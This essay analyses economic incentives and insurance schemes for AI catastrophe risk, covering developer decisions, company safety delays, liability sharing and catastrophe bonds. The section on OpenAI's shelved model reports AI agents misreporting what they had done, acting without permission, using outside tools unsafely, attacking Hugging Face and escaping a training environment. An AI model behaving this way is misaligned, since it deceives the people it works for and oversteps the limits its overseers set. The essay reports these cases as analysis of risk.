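Even the threat of extinction may not be enough to make a developer hold back, as Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). In one of her examples, a person must decide whether to deploy the largest model so far or try to call off the project. The person thinks some future model will threaten humanity, but sees only a 1% chance that this is the one. Calling off the project would badly damage the person's career. If they value humanity's future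 less than ten times as much as their career, avoiding a 1% chance of losing that future is worth less than a tenth of their career to them, which is less than they would lose by calling off the project.

The person in this example is neither ignorant nor especially selfish. Most of the loss would fall on other people, so someone who cares a great deal about humanity, but not overwhelmingly more than about their own life, will still take more risk than is good for everyone. Grace adds that the danger may be decades away, so the person could have plenty of time to enjoy the benefits first.

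People also have less reason to hold back if they expect someone else to go ahead. If calling off a project would end a person's career, a 1% risk of catastrophe justifies doing so only if they value humanity's future at 100 careers or more. If there is an 80% chance that another company would deploy an equally dangerous model anyway, the figure rises to 500. Competition weakens the case for delaying or abandoning a system more than the case for precautions such as better testing, because a developer that makes its own model safer removes some risk whatever its rivals do.

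Grace's example depends on a low probability of catastrophe, and some people inside the companies think the probability is much higher. According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned that leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", while a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. At 10%, someone who valued humanity's future more than ten times as much as their own career would give up that career to remove the risk, as long as nobody else would take their place.

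A person who accepts these odds may still keep working if they think their rivals are more dangerous. In a discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the commenter RogerDearnaley imagines a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, and only a 60% chance if someone else does. If a good outcome is certain when nobody builds it, the developer should stop only if it has at least a 50% chance of getting everyone else to stop too. Several developers can reason this way at once, but at most one of them can be the safest.

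### How much risk people might accept for growth

Some risk may be worth taking if AI brings large enough benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much. In a simple version of the problem, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year (g) but has a 1% yearly chance (δ) of ending humanity. People can run it for T years, then switch it off and keep what they have gained. They choose T to maximise

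e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

the chance of surviving that long multiplied by the wellbeing, u, that people get from their consumption at the end. Consumption starts at c₀. People should stop once a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, which is 10 times with these figures. Jones starts with a year of life worth about 6 times a year's consumption.

How long people should run a potentially lethal AI depends on how much extra consumption adds to their wellbeing as they get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, they should run it for 40 years, which would make consumption 55 times as high but carry a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. A billionaire founder gains little from consuming more, so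 money alone is a poor reason for them to gamble.

Longer life is a much stronger reason to accept a risk of extinction. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying each year and values each future year 1% less than the one before. If AI halved the yearly chance of dying, the value of the person's remaining life would rise by a third, and the person would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction in exchange. Jones also finds that people would accept far larger risks if AI made them live longer.

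In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He gives these as reasons for urgency, but he also argues for slowing down, so we cannot infer from them how large a risk he would accept. They do show why fear of death might push a developer both to move faster and to be more cautious.

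In his simple calculation, Jones counts only people alive today and assumes that everyone shares the gains. But a developer who accepts the risk also accepts it for people who would have refused, and for future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe.

### Shareholders who own a bit of everything

Many investors own shares in hundreds of companies, and a catastrophe would hurt those companies too. Suppose an index fund owns 1% of the $1.75 trillion developer ($17.5 billion) and 1% of other companies worth $60 trillion in total ($600 billion). If the $10 trillion catastrophe wiped out the developer's value and cut that of the other companies by 10%, the fund would lose $77.5 billion. Halving the yearly risk is worth $387.5 million a year to the fund, and its share of the $20 billion precaution costs $200 million. The precaution is therefore worth buying for the fund, but not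 for an investor who owns only the developer.

Competition also matters less to an index fund. If a developer delays a model and loses $10 billion of profit to a rival, a fund that owns equal shares of both companies loses almost nothing. But the fund still loses money only from harm that lowers share prices, so a disease that killed a million poor people in countries with no stock market might barely affect it.

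Funds have sometimes challenged a company's management. In 2021, Engine No. 1, a small investment firm that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on its board because large index-fund managers voted with it. But Engine No. 1 argued mainly that Exxon's strategy was bad for Exxon. It would be harder to persuade shareholders to make one company less profitable for the sake of their other investments.

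The law gives index funds little power to make a company consider their other holdings. A Meta shareholder, James McRitchie, argued in court that the company's directors should consider how its conduct affected investors who also owned the rest of the market. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2024 and held that directors owe their duty to shareholders as owners of that particular company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects, but this does not let an index fund tell them how much to spend on safety.

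Voting power is another obstacle. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes through special shares that carry ten votes each, so an index fund that votes against them will normally lose. The fund has to hold what is in the index, and selling its shares would not make the catastrophe less likely anyway. Diversified shareholders therefore have much less power than the founders to make the developer cautious, even though they have a better financial reason to want caution.

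### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can make its competitors more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible, then uses "market-like forces" to spread them. Other companies can copy Anthropic's published safety methods, and its risk reports help the public judge the whole industry.

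Amodei's main example is hiring. Many of the people Anthropic recruits choose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect among customers and in the media.

Job candidates can respond to how a company behaves before it has an accident. Customers can learn almost nothing from a clean safety record for decades, but a skilled researcher can read a company's safety policies, ask friends who work there and turn down an offer within a week. Since a handful of researchers can make a large difference to an AI company, losing them could matter more than losing thousands of subscribers.

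In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that these signals are always accurate. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice because they think the company wants to hear it, and its rivals may then overestimate how much the practice matters. Candidates also see policies more easily than results, so a company that wants to attract them has some of the same incentive to focus on what is visible.

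Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic has to build some of the most capable systems to have this influence, which makes its rivals hurry too. Amodei acknowledges this tension, writing that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards but that being ahead also speeds up the field. The strategy reduces the total risk only if the improvement in safety outweighs the risk added by faster development. Suppose it lowers the risk of each new generation of models from 1% to 0.8%, but developers release three generations in the time they would otherwise have taken to release two. The total risk over that time rises from about 2% to 2.4%.

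AI companies compete for the good opinion of their employees, but many employees evidently do not expect this to make the companies cautious enough. In July 2026, more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support work on ways to slow down automated AI development, and the number of signatures later reached 1,386. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

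### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than the company's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking for permission or turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The work that customers pay for had therefore made the model more useful without fixing these faults.

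Shelving the Astra model must have cost OpenAI some revenue. OpenAI had called the model "state-of-the-art" in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company has published no estimate of the lost revenue. It expected its next models to be even more capable, so it may have lost only the sales it would have made before one of them was ready.

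Concern for its ordinary reputation could explain OpenAI's decision, without any special concern about catastrophe. A business that asks an agent to tidy its files will be furious if the agent deletes some and then lies about it. OpenAI's researchers found the faults before release, but customers would probably have found them soon afterwards. The case is therefore good evidence that shared precautions can work, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that pleased every customer and had a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic.

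Recent events had also alarmed OpenAI. In August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited two signs of growing risk: its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company says it did so "at a real competitive cost". Serious incidents can evidently make a developer more careful before a catastrophe, but a danger that produced no such warning would not have prompted this pause.

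### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

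Other changes may set Anthropic back as much as the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work, and it is now moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Constantin reports that some launches slipped as a result, and that the reassigned staff include several of the company's most senior capabilities researchers.

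Amodei and Lifland (2026) disagree about how much the delay slows Anthropic down. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

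Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland thinks this could matter more than the delay. If the company kept waiting 14 days each time while AI took over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

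There are less flattering explanations for the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and was about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Amodei also wants Congress to make every developer slow down, and that request looks more convincing from a company that has already done so. Anthropic has a commercial reason to protect the weights in any case, since they are among the most valuable things it owns.

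The company was under public pressure too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. If the delay was a response to this pressure, public standing influenced a developer before any catastrophe, as those who defend reputation as a safeguard would hope.

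Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.86% that day, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Even if the shares usually moved three times as much as the index, they rose about 11.5 percentage points more than expected. But six days of earlier trading are too few for an event study, and the shares had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before anyone had read the essay.

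Other news could also explain the rise. Nolan describes weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) mentions a Reuters report that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The article also suggests that some investors were looking for a bargain after the shares fell below their offer price, and that others thought the safety measures made the company more trustworthy.

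An earlier delay is harder to attribute to public pressure. Amodei told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. Few people outside the industry had heard of the company then, so it had little public reputation to protect. But this is Amodei's own account, and Anthropic was then a small start-up that did not yet have shareholders expecting it to justify a trillion-dollar valuation.

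Neither of Anthropic's delays shows that it will spend more on safety than its owners' financial interest would justify. Suppose its next model would have raised sales by 20%. At its third-quarter rate of sales, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion in revenue. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, the delay would be financially justified if it lowered the chance of losing the company by at least about 0.09 percentage points. But if the delay let rivals permanently take customers worth 1% of the company, it would cost $17.5 billion. It would then be financially justified only if it removed the entire 1% risk in the main example.

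## Insurance, shared liability and catastrophe bonds

The owners of an AI company would spend more on preventing a catastrophe if they had to pay for the harm the company cannot cover. Several proposals try to achieve this by bringing in money from insurers, rival developers, shareholders, bond investors or the government. Anyone who might have to pay for a company's failures has a reason to charge careless companies more, but can do so only if they can tell which ones are careless.

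### When compulsory insurance makes companies more careful

People who could not pay for the accidents they might cause have little financial reason to insure against them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $10,000 and a 10% chance of doing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected loss is $1,000. Buying $1,000 of cover would cost $100 and leave $9,900 at risk, which raises the expected cost to $1,090. The extra $90 would go towards compensation that the person would not otherwise pay, so hardly anyone in this position will buy insurance unless the law requires it.

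Compulsory insurance can make people more careful. Suppose someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Cutting that chance to 0.9% saves them $100 on average. If they must carry $500,000 of cover and the insurer sets the premium according to how careful they are, the same reduction also takes $500 off the premium.

If an insurer cannot observe how careful its policyholders are, it cannot adjust their premiums to match, and insurance makes them less careful. Policyholders who could have paid for the harm themselves now leave most of the cost to the insurer. Those whom an accident would have ruined anyway have less to lose once they have paid the premium. Shavell finds that requiring a minimum level of assets may then be better than insurance, because it keeps out those with the least to lose without making everyone else less careful.

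The $1.75 trillion company in the main example has a 1% yearly chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. It would need $8.25 trillion of insurance to cover the part it could not pay, at a fair premium of $82.5 billion a year. If the insurer could see that a precaution had halved the risk, the premium would fall by $41.25 billion. The precaution is already worth $8.75 billion to the owners, so its total value to them would be $50 billion, the same as its value to society. If the insurer could not see the precaution, the owners would save nothing on the premium. They would also have slightly less to lose after paying it, so the precaution would be worth only about $8.3 billion to them.

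Nobody could sell that much insurance. Trout estimates that all American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion to absorb losses, and they also need that money for hurricanes and car crashes.

Compulsory cover is more practical for small developers. The start-up worth $500 million, with a 1% yearly chance of enabling a $10 billion cyberattack, would pay at most $2.5 million a year to halve that chance. With $2 billion of compulsory cover and a premium that reflected its precautions, it would pay up to $12.5 million, five times as much but still only a quarter of the $50 million that the precaution is worth to society. Some start-ups could not afford the premium and would close, as many small Texas drillers did when the state made them arrange cover.

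### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act limits what the owners of American nuclear plants owe after an accident and requires them to buy insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. The owner of each plant must buy $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers total about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether victims should receive more.

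Victims of a very large accident might wait years for the money, because owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year. At that rate, they would need almost seven years to pay their full share.

The first layer rewards precautions to some extent. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurers that sells it, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and charges more for those that do badly. Trout notes that its ratings tend to agree with the government regulator's. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average premium of only $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, so even a large discount would pay for very little safety equipment. In the second layer, every reactor owes the same amount, however well it is run.

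No American accident has yet needed the second layer. The most expensive, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The meltdowns at Fukushima caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the liability limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

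Critics call the limit a subsidy because nuclear companies do not pay for the worst accidents they might cause. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers, and that owners must give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation.

Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes recalculated it in 1998 as about $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. The estimate depends mostly on how likely a terrible accident is. Suppose such an accident would do $100 billion of damage, about $84 billion more than the limit. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 per reactor, the subsidy is worth about $840,000 a year, but if the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is worth $8.4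 million. People whose estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of ten would likewise struggle to agree on whether a limit was generous.

The Act also covers contractors that run the government's nuclear sites. For these contractors, the Department of Energy pays all damages, up to $16.6 billion per accident. The department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) argues that this arrangement is cost-effective and has no adequate alternative. Since the contractors don't pay damages, the department uses other means to keep them careful, including fines for breaking safety rules.

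*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar structure for advanced AI, with compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for the rare, very large ones. CSIS also recommends that Congress prepare a federal layer, but warns against copying the nuclear law too closely. The US has about a hundred reactors, in known places and under one regulator, and officials can easily tell when one has had an accident. A fault in a popular AI model could harm thousands of companies at once, and officials would have to decide which of their losses were due to the fault.

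The nuclear scheme can also spread the cost of one accident across many reactors, but if only four AI developers belonged to such a scheme, each would have to promise $750 billion to cover a $3 trillion loss. And if the federal layer were free, developers would gain nothing by making the largest catastrophes less likely.

### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Trout argues that an insurance law for AI should apply to few companies and cover few risks, but require large policies. Only the most advanced developers would have to buy cover, for at least about $2 billion each. Their policies would have to include specified catastrophes that insurers normally exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure and attacks with biological weapons. A broad law that required $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents would do much less. Insurers would exclude the catastrophes if they could,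 then sell cheap policies and wait to learn from claims how much to charge.

Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive has no independent reason to question what its parent is doing. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered using one.

Trout expects that ordinary insurers would refuse to sell policies much larger than $500 million, so the law would have to create a new insurer. He would prefer a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. If developers failed to set one up, the government could force existing insurers to form a pool, at a higher price. Mutuals have a good record of preventing losses, partly because members understand each other's business and share the savings when accidents become rarer. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and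 Kvist, uses as its model America's first fire mutual, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 and which encouraged people to build in brick.

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) develop the idea of a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to do this, and that most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers write, without experts investigating what went wrong.

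Trout, Kvist and Dattani all work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could benefit if more developers had to buy it. According to a note in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026), Trout finished the underlying research before he joined the company, and the company did not fund it.

A $2 billion policy would have little direct effect on the largest developers' finances. If the company in the main example had one, halving its 1% yearly risk would save the mutual $10 million a year on average, compared with $8.75 billion for the owners. Trout says insurers might charge 6% to 10% of the amount insured for much smaller policies. Even at 10%, the premium would be $200 million a year, so a developer could never save more than that in premiums by becoming safer.

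The mutual could have more influence through its right to refuse cover. If the law required a developer to have insurance before training its next model, and the mutual refused to provide it until the developer fixed its security, the developer could lose far more than $200 million. But a mutual with four or five members might hesitate to shut one of them down, and the members might agree on rules that suited them all. Trout sees a related danger if courts use a negligence rule and judge each company by the industry's usual practices. A single insurer could then keep its payments low by keeping the industry's standards low. He therefore prefers strict liability, under which weak standards would not excuse anyone from paying.

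### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman would make the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible company could not. They would normally pay only after that company had run out of money, so it would have as much to lose as before. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman models the scheme on American funds in which solvent insurers pay the policyholders of one that has failed.

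Suppose the $1.75 trillion company causes $3 trillion of harm and can pay out its full value in damages. It has three rivals, worth $1.25 trillion, $1.9 trillion and $3.3 trillion, and a regulator has set their shares at 40%, 20% and 40%. The table shows who would bear the loss, in billions of dollars, under Trout's proposal and under Friedman's.

| | Neither scheme | $2 billion of compulsory insurance | Shared liability |
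|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of the responsible company | 1,750 | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Insurer | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rival developers | 0 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Victims | 1,250 | 1,248 | 0 |

The insurance covers less than a thousandth of the harm, while shared liability covers all of it. The rivals pay $500 billion, $250 billion and $500 billion, so the smallest loses 40% of its value because of someone else's mistake.

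Shared liability would also give rivals a reason to care about precautions that the responsible company's owners undervalue. If the yearly chance of the $3 trillion catastrophe is 1%, halving it is worth $8.75 billion a year to the owners and $6.25 billion to the rivals. Together they would pay $15 billion, the precaution's full value to society. Containment that reduced the harm from $3 trillion to $1.75 trillion would be worth even more to the rivals, saving them $12.5 billion a year on average, although it would save the owners nothing.

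Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, inspecting each other's work and perhaps forming mutuals. Oxford Law Blogs (2025), a shorter version of the proposal, notes that many of the largest American law firms insure each other through mutuals even though they compete for clients. Nuclear companies also began inspecting and grading each other's plants after Three Mile Island, though they had reason to fear stricter regulation as well as higher bills. AI developers guard their research closely, and each might use an inspection to slow a competitor. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that developers could cooperate on safety without being sued.

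The shares may not reward precautions well. Friedman suggests estimating a company's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to check, but they measure a developer's size much more than its care. A company could reduce what it owes by training a smaller model, but not by doubling its spending on security. Shavell's condition applies to rivals as much as to insurers, since they need to observe a company's precautions before its bill can depend on them.

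The rivals could also lose much of their value just when victims needed compensation. If the catastrophe cut the value of every AI company by 60%, the four would together be worth $3.28 trillion, barely more than the harm. The responsible company could pay only $700 billion, and the smallest rival would owe $920 billion but be worth only $500 billion. The other two rivals or the victims would have to bear its unpaid share. A $10 trillion catastrophe would exceed the combined value of all four companies even before any fall in their value.

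Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme does nothing if courts rarely hold the first company liable. If victims cannot prove whose model caused the harm, the rivals owe nothing either.

### Unlimited liability for shareholders

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay when a company could not compensate people it had harmed. Each would owe part of the unpaid damages in proportion to their shareholding, so nobody would have to cover for a shareholder who could not pay. Ordinary lenders could still claim only against the company, because they had chosen to deal with it.

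After the $3 trillion catastrophe, someone with $1,000 of shares in the responsible company would lose the $1,000 and owe another $714. A founder with a 2% stake would lose $35 billion and owe another $25 billion. After a $10 trillion catastrophe, both would again lose their shares, and the small shareholder would also owe about $4,700 and the founder $165 billion.

This would make investors price the risk. If they thought a developer was careless, they would pay less for its shares, and its managers would find it harder to raise money. But investors cannot easily see a developer's precautions, and if they cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will pay less for shares in both.

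Shareholders can also pay only so much, and they can sell their shares to people with less to lose. The law professor Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that dangerous companies' shares would end up with investors whose assets a court could not reach, including some abroad. Hansmann and Kraakman had tried to prevent last-minute sales by holding liable whoever owned the shares when managers first learned that large claims were likely, but that rule would not stop such investors from buying years earlier.

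California held shareholders liable for their share of a company's debts until 1931, and Mark Weinstein later found no sign that share prices changed when the rule ended. Shareholders can evidently tolerate some personal liability, but no California company of the time could have left them owing a trillion dollars.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes on to investors. The investors put money into a separate fund and receive high interest. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money, which helps pay for the damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI catastrophes, with developers paying the interest.

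An independent safety index would help set each developer's interest rate, much as a credit rating affects what a borrower pays. The article assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average and would want 10% to 14% in interest, because nobody knows the true risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund could hold about $350 million to $500 million. The article estimates it might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within a few years.

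Even $5 billion would cover only one six-hundredth of the $3 trillion loss. The reward for safety would also be small. A developer with $1 billion of bonds would save $40 million a year if a better score on the index cut its rate from 14% to 10%. The bonds might also make the developer less careful about accidents it could have paid for itself, because investors would now cover part of the loss.

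Investors would also have to agree in advance on what counted as an AI catastrophe. The bond could pay out once a court awarded damages, but victims might then wait years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a certain amount of computing power, would release the money faster, but the event might happen without a catastrophe or fail to happen during one. A third option is to pay when losses across the industry reach a certain total, which avoids arguments about who was responsible but makes each developer's own precautions matter less.

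Hurricanes rarely move the stock market, which is one reason investors like hurricane bonds. An AI catastrophe would probably bring down AI shares at the same time, so investors might demand even higher interest on AI catastrophe bonds. Some investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. The bonds might still provide useful information, because developers would have to submit to audits before anyone would buy the bonds. If nobody bought them at a plausible price, that would suggest investors thought the risk was higher than the developers did.

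### Paying the government in advance

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover the catastrophes private insurers cannot, and charge developers for it in advance. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, based on how likely experts thought various disasters were and how much harm they would do.

Developers know more about their models than the government does, but they have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would therefore survey independent experts along with the developers and pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The method pays the most for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

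Suppose experts are asked whether a certain kind of training run has more than a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. If 30% say yes but the experts had predicted, on average, that only 15% would, those who said yes score well because their answer was more common than predicted, and those who said no score badly because theirs was less common (70% instead of 85%). People tend to think their own opinion is more widespread than others expect, so an honest answer gives them the best chance of a high score, as long as they think most others are answering honestly too.

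A developer could still gain more from a lower fee than from a good score. Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee, keeping developers a small minority of the experts, and fining anyone who colludes.

In the main example, a fee for the $8.25 trillion that the company could not pay would be $82.5 billion a year. If the fee fell in proportion to the risk, the owners would want to spend as much on precautions as society would want them to. But the fee is more than Anthropic's yearly revenue, so a company like it could not pay and would have to stop training models that carried this much risk. That might be the best outcome if the 1% estimate were right, but if the true risk were a hundredth as large, the fee would stop a useful technology for no good reason.

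Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power behind a model, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms, and fixing the fee scale for a year at a time. This would discourage larger training runs. But unless experts also judged each developer separately, a careful company would pay as much as a careless one with the same computing power. The government made this mistake with its early nuclear fees, which depended only on a plant's maximum power output and so rewarded operators only for building smaller plants.

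The fees would help pay for safety research that many developers could use. Trout would have the government add the most money to projects that several developers supported. Under the formula he recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If only one developer contributed, giving $4 million, the government would add nothing.

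### Pricing a catastrophe that has never happened

Every scheme that charges for risk needs a rough estimate of its size. Car insurers can estimate risk from past crashes, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. AI losses so far do not help much either. CSIS lists examples ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for bad advice from an airline's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

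Insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters well without much data. Trout describes a 1981 study that used nuclear premiums to infer how often insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core, which was about once in every 400 years of operation. The best-known government study had estimated once in 20,000 years, and the rate later observed was closer to the insurers' estimate. Life insurers had also planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well.

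Insurers have done badly with disasters they had not thought of. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not imagined long lockdowns, and lost heavily in 2020. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have recognised, even if they are unsure how likely it is. His examples are encouraging for AI, but insurers had limited their largest nuclear and cyber losses, so their profits do not show that they could price a loss of trillions.

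In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to recognise more dangers in advance. One group would write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, including what might cause or stop each one. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each catastrophe was and what it would cost. Suppose the first set of accounts adds up to an expected loss of $6 billion a year. If someone then thinks of a plausible $5 trillion disaster and the underwriters give it a 0.1% yearly chance, the total rises to $11 billion, because the earlier estimate included nothing for that disaster.

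Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should also require them to price the most severe AI risks. This is a good answer to the claim that insurers cannot price anything without past losses, but a weaker one to the worry that they will get the price wrong, because an underwriter cannot tell from a vivid story whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.01%. An estimate ten times too low would still make developers more careful than a price of zero would, though far less careful than they should be.

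### Insurers' retreat and the lesson from cyber insurance

Many insurers would rather avoid AI risk than price it. More than 60 asked regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from policies, according to CSIS. One insurer's proposed wording rules out claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because someone claimed that AI was involved. A few specialist companies sell AI insurance, but they cap coverage at $25 million to $50 million.

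Insurers worry especially about one model failing for thousands of customers at once, because they normally cover claims with premiums from many people who are unlikely to have accidents at the same time.

The retreat mostly affects businesses that use AI, and it may discourage some of them from using it carelessly or at all. It also shows that private insurers will not start covering catastrophes simply because developers need the insurance. This is consistent with Trout's proposal, which assumes that the government will have to step in, as it did with nuclear power, but it counts against any plan that would make developers buy large policies and leave the market to supply them.

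The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI much safer even if they covered it. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they look at insurance against hacking. As CSIS summarises their argument, insurers competed on price and coverage, and asked customers for few serious security improvements. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff mainly recommend that regulators make companies report AI incidents in a standard form, so that insurers and others can learn from them.

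Trout replies that insurers do not need a precise price for every company. They can refuse to cover a company that lacks a basic protection, as some cyber insurers do with customers without two-step logins. They can also charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale, which may at least slow the most dangerous work. Both measures are reasonable, but neither gives a developer much reason to go beyond a checklist or look for dangers the insurer does not know about.

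A single insurer might do better than the competing cyber insurers did. It could pay for research into what makes AI systems safer without a rival using the results to take its customers, and careless developers could not switch to a less demanding insurer. American Nuclear Insurers has this advantage, but its engineers inspect reactors that stay in one place and change slowly. AI developers release new models every few months and sometimes keep the most dangerous ones private. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted access and outdated tests left insurers unable to judge the most advanced models. Even a specialised mutual would not meet Shavell's condition without a right to inspect those models.

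### Catastrophes that nobody survives

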